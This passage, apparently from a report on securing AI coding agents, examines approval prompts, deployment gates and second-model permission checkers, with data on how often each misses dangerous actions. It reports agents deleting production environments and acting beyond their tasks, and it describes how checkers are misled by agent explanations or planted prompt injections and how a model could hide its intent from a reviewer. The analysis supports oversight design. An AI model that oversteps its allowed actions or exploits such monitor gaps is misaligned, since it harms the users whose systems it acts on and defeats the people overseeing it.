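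Teams can limit this in several ways. GitHub creates a temporary token for each job, and a setting in the workflow file can restrict it to reading code. Many teams evidently don't set such limits, since almost all the workflows in the analysis that Parkinson and colleagues cite had more access than they needed. Teams can also withhold the separate GitHub permission for editing workflow files from the agent's token. That permission does not cover the scripts that a workflow calls, so it is safest to keep valuable secrets out of any job that runs unreviewed code. Given what happened to Cline, jobs that handle untrusted text should not share a cache with jobs that publish releases.

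The last gate is a deployment approval. On GitHub, a team can define an environment called production and store the production credentials there. A job that needs them waits until a named reviewer approves, and the team can bar the person who started the deployment from approving it. The team can also restrict the environment to the main branch, so only merged code can reach production.

Amazon added a human check of this kind, mandatory peer review for access to production, after an outage in December 2025. According to Docker, which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, an engineer asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a small bug in a tool for tracking cloud spending. Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and it deleted and rebuilt the production environment. The tool was down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Amazon disputes the emphasis on AI. It blames a misconfigured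 role and argues that any developer tool, or a person, could have caused the same outage. Either explanation supports requiring peer review.

A deployment gate works only if the agent has no other way to change the same system. Grigorev's agent could delete the course platform without a pull request or a pipeline because it could call Amazon directly. A team using Terraform can prevent this by splitting the work between two credentials. The agent gets one that can read the infrastructure but not change it, which is enough to produce a plan listing what Terraform would create, alter and delete. A pipeline uses the other to apply the saved plan after someone approves it. With this setup, the agent's `terraform destroy` would have failed, and a plan for the same deletion would have listed the production database by name.

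## Approval by a person

An approval prompt comes before an individual tool call, whereas merge and deployment approvals come after the agent has finished its work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. The user usually knows best what the task was meant to include, but can use that knowledge only if they read the prompt and can tell from it what will happen.

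### What a prompt shows

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs the login project's tests, unless a rule already allows them. The prompt has the heading "Bash command", a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test` and a question about whether to proceed. Anthropic documents four answers:

- **Yes** runs the command this once.
- **Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`** also saves an allow rule for later sessions.
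- **Yes, and switch to auto mode** hands later approvals to the permission checker. Some prompts don't offer this.
- **No** blocks the command.

On most prompts, the developer can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. The agent normally stops after a refusal without a comment, but if there is a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working.

When an agent asks to run a single command, "don't ask again" is the riskiest answer because it also approves commands that nobody has seen yet. Claude Code offers it only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. For file edits, the wider approval lasts only until the session ends.

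Before answering an approval prompt, the developer has to work out what the command will do and whether the task calls for it. The prompt is often a poor guide because it does not show the code that a script will run. For example, the prompt for `npm test` looks the same even if the agent has just changed the test script.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. Some reports fall into both groups.

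### The experiment with 1,053 testers

As approval prompts accumulate, people start to click through them without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues point out that one request to refactor a login module can trigger dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's own work.

Anthropic published an experiment on this in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, which took place in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to Claude Code's permission checker.

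The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the checker blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the checker alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The miss rate was therefore 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for the checker. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the checker alone.

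Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved roughly five in six dangerous commands even early on.

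With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, but how well the result applies to real projects is much less certain. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them, and a developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably look harder. However, the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, while many of the actions in Anthropic's incident log looked like reasonable steps towards the user's goal, which makes them harder for a person to spot.

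Anthropic published no figures from the experiment on how much legitimate work either check would have stopped. Willison agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, but points out that the checker still let 11% of the commands through.

The experiment measured people clicking through a stream of prompts, and someone who studies each prompt could do far better. When Anthropic first described the checker, it wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for users who review every action carefully.

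### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic says that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier report. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless.

By contrast, users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts. A rejection may often be a request for a better plan, so the rates for plans and commands don't measure the same thing. Still, they suggest that people who approve commands with little scrutiny are willing to disagree with the agent when it asks about the work as a whole.

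A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Anthropic recommends bypassing checks only in isolated environments such as containers, but has not reported how many of these sessions ran in one.

As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to approve fewer actions individually and watch the agent more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but not when it deletes a database in nine seconds.

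Developers who check an agent's code closely do not necessarily check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven types of action, such as installing software or reading sensitive files. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

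Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed in each file, were more careful with four of the seven types of action.

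These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without a close look can be sensible. They still matter for who is responsible for an action, because an approval records that a person authorised it, whether or not they understood it. In the same survey, 46% worried about being held responsible for code they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

### What practitioners weigh

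Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they decide, then surveyed 115 more to see whether the same patterns were common. The 107 who answered the permission questions judged requests mainly by how much harm they could do and whether they fitted the task:

| Response | Kind of request or circumstance | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
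| | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Clearly limited scope | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | Request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Administrator (root) access | 56.1% |

Two of these preferences can conflict. Almost everyone is comfortable with read-only access, but reading the login project's `.env` file also gives the agent access to passwords, which most respondents said they would never allow. A developer who is less careful with read-only commands could therefore approve this one.

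Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Others approved without much thought when they had a deadline.

Salerno and colleagues warn against software that uses past approvals to infer what a user wants, because a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or time pressure. The "Don't ask again" option carries a similar risk, since a developer may choose it only to stop the interruptions.

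A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee, debugging with Codex, refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether this complied with the refusals. Claude Code's checker encourages agents to look for a safer alternative after a block, which is useful if the developer objected to one command. If the developer objected to the whole approach, the agent needs to be told so. For example, an agent told not to read a password file could still obtain the password another way, unless it is told not to attempt anything that needs the password.

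The interviewees and survey respondents volunteered, many through the researchers' own contacts, and they described their habits from memory. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that its testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, though the groups and the stakes were different.

### Rules that say "ask"

If people decide badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance for $12 or reading the user's bank transactions.

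The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven out-of-scope actions, to the participant. Before the day began, participants in the third group wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The options for each rule were "allow", "ask" and "never".

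| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User-written rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-scope prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with rules blocked the smallest share of out-of-scope actions. After statistical adjustment, its share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its difference from the model-screened group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

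Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

This group did worse than people who had no rules. "Ask" rules alone cannot explain the difference, since both groups saw the same kind of prompt. The people with rules approved out-of-scope requests much more often when they saw them, and Yan's experiment cannot show why. Having written rules may have made them feel that the dangerous cases were already taken care of, but nobody has tested that.

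Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, because a person offered travel insurance may decide to buy it. But in 56 cases, the rule was "ask" even though the participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take that action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

The money and data in Yan's experiment were imaginary, and developers may behave differently with their own repositories. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, though an analysis without them gave a similar result. The login team's ask rule on `git push` blocks nothing by itself, so its value depends on how carefully someone answers the prompt. If the agent should never do something, a deny rule or a narrower credential is safer. In the experiment, a "never" rule on private information would have stopped every out-of-scope action in that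 category without blocking any useful one, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

### Asking less often and showing more

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that oversight of each action is "already showing strain". The alternatives it lists include reviewing plans before the agent starts and flagging actions that cannot be undone.

The simplest change is to ask for approval less often, such as only for steps that reach outside a sandbox. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this, but it may not be enough. Yan's model-screened group had eight fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action, yet was no better at refusing out-of-scope actions. The 18-action session may have been too short for fatigue to matter much.

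Wu and colleagues recommend letting agents take low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and forbidding some actions altogether. They advise teams to agree on the categories. In their survey, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom agents had, while differences between kinds of work accounted for 2.1%. Without a shared policy, one developer might closely supervise a risky database change that another wouldn't supervise at all.

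In plan review, the developer decides while already thinking about the task and before the agent has changed anything. The developer can object, for example, to replacing the login library when a small fix would do. Plan review can catch the kind of problem developers most often notice. Wu and colleagues found that 65% stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, compared with 34% who did so because it was about to run a risky command.

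*Waypoint* (2026) points out that approving a plan does not show that anyone read it carefully. In one deployment it describes, engineers approved 82% of the plans an agent produced. A list of steps also doesn't show which steps rest on guesses about the code. And the agent may depart from the plan, as it would have to if it found that the login tests fail because of an outdated library. Permission rules and a sandbox have to keep the agent within what the developer approved, and the developer should review the plan again if it changes significantly.

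Approval prompts could also show what an action will do, as a Terraform plan does, instead of only its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested this with a model as the approver. The paper paired each dangerous task with a safe one in which the corresponding command was harmless. Without information about effects, which a stricter approver would also have lacked, the model blocked 61.8% of the safe commands as well as many dangerous ones. With a report of each command's observed effects, it blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and only 1.0% of the safe ones.

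People may not benefit as much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The study used question-answering tasks rather than dangerous commands, so a preview of the files a command would delete might still work better. To find out, designers would have to measure how many bad actions people refuse, because confidence can rise without any improvement in safety.

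Whether an action needs a prompt can depend on whether it can be undone. A developer can review an edit to a source file later because Git can restore the file, but nobody can take back a password once the agent has posted it publicly. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings for those that can't. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. None of these studies tested whether such features lead to better decisions.

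Anthropic still recommends that people manually review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Manual review is most practical when such changes are rare enough for the reviewer to examine each one and someone has checked beforehand that a backup can be restored.

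## Approval by a second model

A permission checker decides in the developer's place whether an action should run. It can review hundreds of actions without tiring, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. However, it can use only the text the harness passes to it, so when a developer asks an agent to delete "the old branches", the checker has to infer whose branches the developer means.

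Claude Code and Codex each have a checker, but they send it different actions and show it different parts of the session.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the permission rules first. A deny rule still blocks, and the login team's ask rule on `git push *` still prompts the developer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a call that no rule settles then takes one of these routes:

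- Read-only actions, such as opening and searching the project's files, run without review.
- Edits to files in the project folder also run without review, apart from some protected paths. The developer can inspect and undo them through version control.
- Nearly everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services and edits elsewhere on the machine.

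The agent can therefore read and rewrite the login code without any check. If it needs to install a newer library, the install command goes to the checker, whose default rules allow libraries listed in the project's files. A command to delete branches on GitHub also goes to the checker, which should block it if the user asked only for a clean-up.

The checker is a language model that works in two stages. First, it is told to err on the side of blocking and answers in one word whether to block the action. If it answers no, the action runs at once. If it answers yes, it gets the same input again and is told to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so Claude Code rarely needs the slower second one.

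The harness gives the checker the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the tool outputs. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could talk the checker into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It removes the outputs because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If an agent reads a malicious file and then tries to send passwords to an outside address, the checker can see, without reading the file, that the user never asked for this.

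When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs, the checker became worse at catching overeager actions. It had the lowest miss rate when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

With the chosen design, if the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, the checker cannot tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made the name up. Anthropic has since also given the checker the project's CLAUDE.md and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a report of which files have uncommitted changes.

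A separate program scans tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds suspicious text, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to keep to the user's request.

Sub-agents need extra checks because the parent agent's task appears in the sub-agent's session where the user's request would normally be, so everything in the task looks authorised. The checker therefore reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, each action while it works, and the whole record when it finishes.

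When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to prompting the user. If nobody is there to prompt, as can happen in an unattended run, current versions refuse the action and let the agent continue. Claude Code originally ended the run instead.

### Codex's Auto-review

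OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex setting of the same name that sends approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. Codex makes these requests when the agent needs to go beyond what the sandbox permits, for instance to reach a blocked website, write outside the workspace or call an app that requires approval. It sends nothing to the second agent if the sandbox already permits the action.

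In the login project, the reviewer would decide whether the agent could save the commit and push it to GitHub.

Trębacz and colleagues explain that a separate agent makes the decision because the main agent has to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a particular action should run.

Codex's reviewer receives more of the session than Claude Code's checker does. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. Codex withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up with read-only commands, though it rarely does.

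OpenAI wants the reviewer to weigh the user's intent, the environment and the likely impact of the action, and much of the evidence for these is in the tool outputs. For example, a list of running jobs may show who owns each one. But the reviewer also receives any text an attacker has planted in the outputs, which Anthropic's design avoids.

According to OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex, the reviewer can approve a low-risk action by itself, or a high-risk one if the user has given enough authorisation. After a refusal, Codex instructs the main agent not to pursue the same outcome another way, and to either find a materially safer alternative or ask the user.

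| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, edits in the project, commands with a narrow allow rule | Anything the sandbox permits, commands with an allow rule |
| Goes to the checker | Most other actions, including shell commands | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and app or MCP calls that need approval |
| Checker receives | User's messages, tool calls, CLAUDE.md | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and their outputs |
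| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then prompts the user | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, then stops the agent's turn |

Claude Code's checker therefore reviews the command to run an unfamiliar test script, but by default Claude Code does not limit the script once it is running. Codex runs the script inside the sandbox without asking anyone for approval.

### The two error rates

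Suppose a checker reviews *D* dangerous or out-of-scope actions and lets *M* of them through. It also reviews *L* legitimate actions and blocks *B* of them. Its error rates are:

Miss rate = *M* / *D*

False-block rate = *B* / *L*

Lower is better for both, but a change that reduces one often increases the other. In March 2026, Anthropic published both rates for auto mode after each stage of the checker:

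| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 10 of them dangerous. With both stages, the expected numbers of errors are:

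Misses: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

False blocks: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The checker would also block the other 8.3 dangerous calls, for about 48 blocks in total. Roughly five in six blocks would be false alarms, even though the checker stops only one legitimate call in 250. With the first stage alone, expected misses would fall to 0.7, but false blocks would rise to about 849. The second stage thus prevents about 800 false blocks for every additional dangerous call it lets through.

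The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The checker may do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the checker treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

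### OpenAI's results from April 2026

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them to run without review. Under manual approval, the user would have been prompted for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

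An approval rate of 99% shows how rarely Auto-review interrupts people. It can't show how often Auto-review approves dangerous actions, because OpenAI does not report how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. The rate at which Auto-review wrongly blocks safe actions is also unclear. On a sample of requests from March, it approved 99.1% of those that users had approved, so it would have refused 0.9%. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because people approve prompts so readily.

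OpenAI measured misses mostly on artificial cases, because its real traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included attempts to delete or tamper with data, although the company considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

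In a third test, Auto-review caught 96.1% of the cases, but OpenAI counted a whole run as caught if Auto-review would have refused at least one action in it. This is easier than catching every dangerous action.

Codex's 9.7% and Claude Code's 17% were measured differently, so they do not show that Codex's checker is better. OpenAI generated its overeager cases, while Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. The two companies also count different actions, because those inside the Codex sandbox never reach the reviewer.

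### Tests and production data from August 2026

When Anthropic announced in August that auto mode would become the default, it published results from two outside evaluators. The first, Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the checker more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public.

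Apollo then tested the checker again, including on attacks Anthropic had never received. On these attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure slightly overstates the checker's performance because it includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from, but the improvement on the unseen attacks is evidence that the changes generalise. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

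The second evaluator, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. It built its own browser connection for both products, so the test did not cover the protections in the companies' own browser tools.

| Agent | Permission setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
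| Latest Claude models (average) | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack in this test without a checker, so auto mode had little left to improve. For Codex, switching from full access to Auto-review cut the attack success rate by more than two-thirds, but the switch also turns on the sandbox, so the drop cannot be attributed to the reviewer alone.

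Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attackers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. The result of zero also comes from only 72 distinct scenarios, each repeated ten times, which provides less information than 720 separate attacks would. Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

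Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on a scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and on a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

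This comparison is closer to real work than any of the tests, but users chose their own mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto said in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that he switches out of auto mode for sessions that touch production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, so manual review would look worse even if the two kinds of review were equally good. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or any adjustment for the type of work.

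Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the checker "is doing real work". False blocks alone could produce the same figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 legitimate calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

### When the request leaves the scope unsaid

In all these tests, a careful outsider could recognise most of the dangerous actions. Everyday requests can be harder to judge. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 69 kinds of operations task in 2,208 different wordings, many of them vague about the target or the action, and nobody approved individual actions. The agents tended to guess instead of asking, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong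 thing or did more than the task required.

AmPermBench, a related benchmark, tests whether a checker catches such guesses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. In the clearest version, the user names one job to cancel. In vaguer versions, the user refers to a range of tickets, drops the word "my", or says only that the stale jobs "could use attention". Each request has a reference list of what the agent may change. The environment also contains similar items that the agent must leave alone, such as a colleague's job with almost the same name.

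The researchers ran Claude Code in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a second model compared each one with the reference answer:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Out of scope | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorised | 22 | 89 | 111 |

The miss rate was 81.0% (115 of 142; 95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), and the false-block rate was 19.8% (22 of 111). A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with the model on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would have changed the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

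Part of the miss rate comes from how the benchmark represents live systems. It keeps its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and the agent often edited those records directly. Claude Code does not send edits in the project folder to the checker, so 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) ran without review. This exemption is less risky in most software projects, where an edit to a source file has no effect on a live system until somebody merges and deploys it. But some projects contain files that control running infrastructure. Among the 160 actions the checker reviewed, it still missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones, and its false-block rate rose to 31.9%.

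The checker blocked more requests when they concerned production or other shared systems. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so the checker made little difference to the outcome.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models and three products. A program labelled the actions using the reference answers, without a model as judge.

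| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

A useful checker should block out-of-scope actions much more often than authorised ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones, while the other two blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones. None of these differences was statistically significant. The table can't be used to rank the checkers because each judged its own agent's actions, and Codex's agent proposed far more out-of-scope actions than the other agents did.

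Sending the same decisions to a more capable model from each company did not help. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict in the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action without one. Blocks on legitimate actions in a separate set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

### Stating the scope

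The main difficulty was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the reference answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user had not mentioned this limit in the request.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and put the same recorded actions to the checkers again:

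| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas no change of model had reduced both. The figures for the original requests differ from those in the first test because a checker does not always make the same decision about the same action. In three tests on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

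The added sentences came from the answer key, so they contained exactly the rules that determined whether an action counted as out of scope. A developer would have to think of those rules before the agent ran into them. The researchers did not test incomplete or mistaken statements, so the 8–26% figure shows how well the checkers apply a complete rule, which real requests often won't contain.

Many of the remaining errors come from the design of each product's checker. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. Claude Code and Qwen Code withhold that output from their checkers. In a test of nine models under a common procedure, stating the scope cut the overall miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut it to 2%. Without a stated scope, the outputs did not help, because knowing that a job belongs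 to a colleague matters only if the user has ruled out colleagues' jobs. The test did not include attackers' text in the checkers' input, so it does not show whether the extra information is worth the risk that led Anthropic to remove it.

Codex's remaining misses stem from its policy, which weighs authorisation against risk. In one of its two runs with the scope stated, the reviewer recognised that the user had not authorised 76 of the 84 actions. It blocked all 46 it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because they seemed limited or reversible. A team that wants every out-of-scope action blocked would need a stricter policy, and Codex lets organisations write their own.

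These results are compatible with the companies' much lower miss rates because the tests differ in three ways. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that someone had considered dangerous, while AmPermBench contains many routine-looking commands aimed at the wrong one of several similar targets. The labels in Anthropic's set came from a person's objection, and those in AmPermBench came from a fixed reference answer. AmPermBench also omits, by design, the authorisation that a checker needs.

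Anthropic instructs the checker to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, an action can be a miss even if the user never prohibited it, and the checker should have blocked many of these actions, though it would then also have blocked the agent's correct guesses.

Teams can help the checker by writing down what the agent may and may not do. For the login bug, the developer could write that the agent may change the login code and its tests, may push only the branch `fix-login`, and may not delete branches. Claude Code's checker treats a stated limit such as "don't push" as a reason to block an action. It rereads the conversation at every check, so it can miss a limit if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Putting the limit in CLAUDE.md avoids that problem because the checker also receives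 that file.

Anthropic states that a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, whereas "force-push this branch" does. A few rules apply even to explicit requests, including the default ban on sending code or secrets to outsiders. The checker treats everything beyond the current project as external unless the organisation describes which repositories, storage and services belong to it. These descriptions are ordinary prose that a model interprets, and a developer's personal exception can override some of the organisation's rules. Anthropic therefore recommends deny rules in managed settings for anything that must never happen.

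### What the developers warn about

Anthropic warns users in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI gives a similar warning about Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues report that in tests by people and by AI, the reviewer was sometimes misled into approving commands the user had not authorised. They expect to fix individual cases, but do not expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees.

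They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. None of the tests above measures this risk in ordinary use.

Both companies suggest monitoring the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic points out that the two methods catch different problems. A checker that reviews actions can block a harmful command even if the agent's stated reasoning seems harmless, while a monitor that reads the reasoning may detect a harmful plan before any single action looks suspicious.

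The developer remains responsible for what a checker approves. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," the Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode for production work told Vorwerck. He decides when to use auto mode by weighing the time it saves against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

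## Records of what the agent did and wrote

If an agent deletes the wrong branch, the team has to find out who gave it the task and whether a person, a saved rule or a permission checker let the command through. The project's git history doesn't show this because it contains only commits, not the other commands the agent ran or any mistakes it fixed before committing. An activity log records those. To find out later whether a model wrote a particular line, the team needs provenance records, which link finished code to whoever or whatever produced it.

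### The activity log

For the push in the login project, a useful log entry would contain at least these fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and session | 14:32, session 118 |
| Who asked | The developer's company account |
| Agent and model | Claude Code, with its version and the model's name |
| Action | `git push origin fix-login` |
| Approval | An ask rule matched, and the developer answered yes |
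| Result | GitHub accepted the branch |

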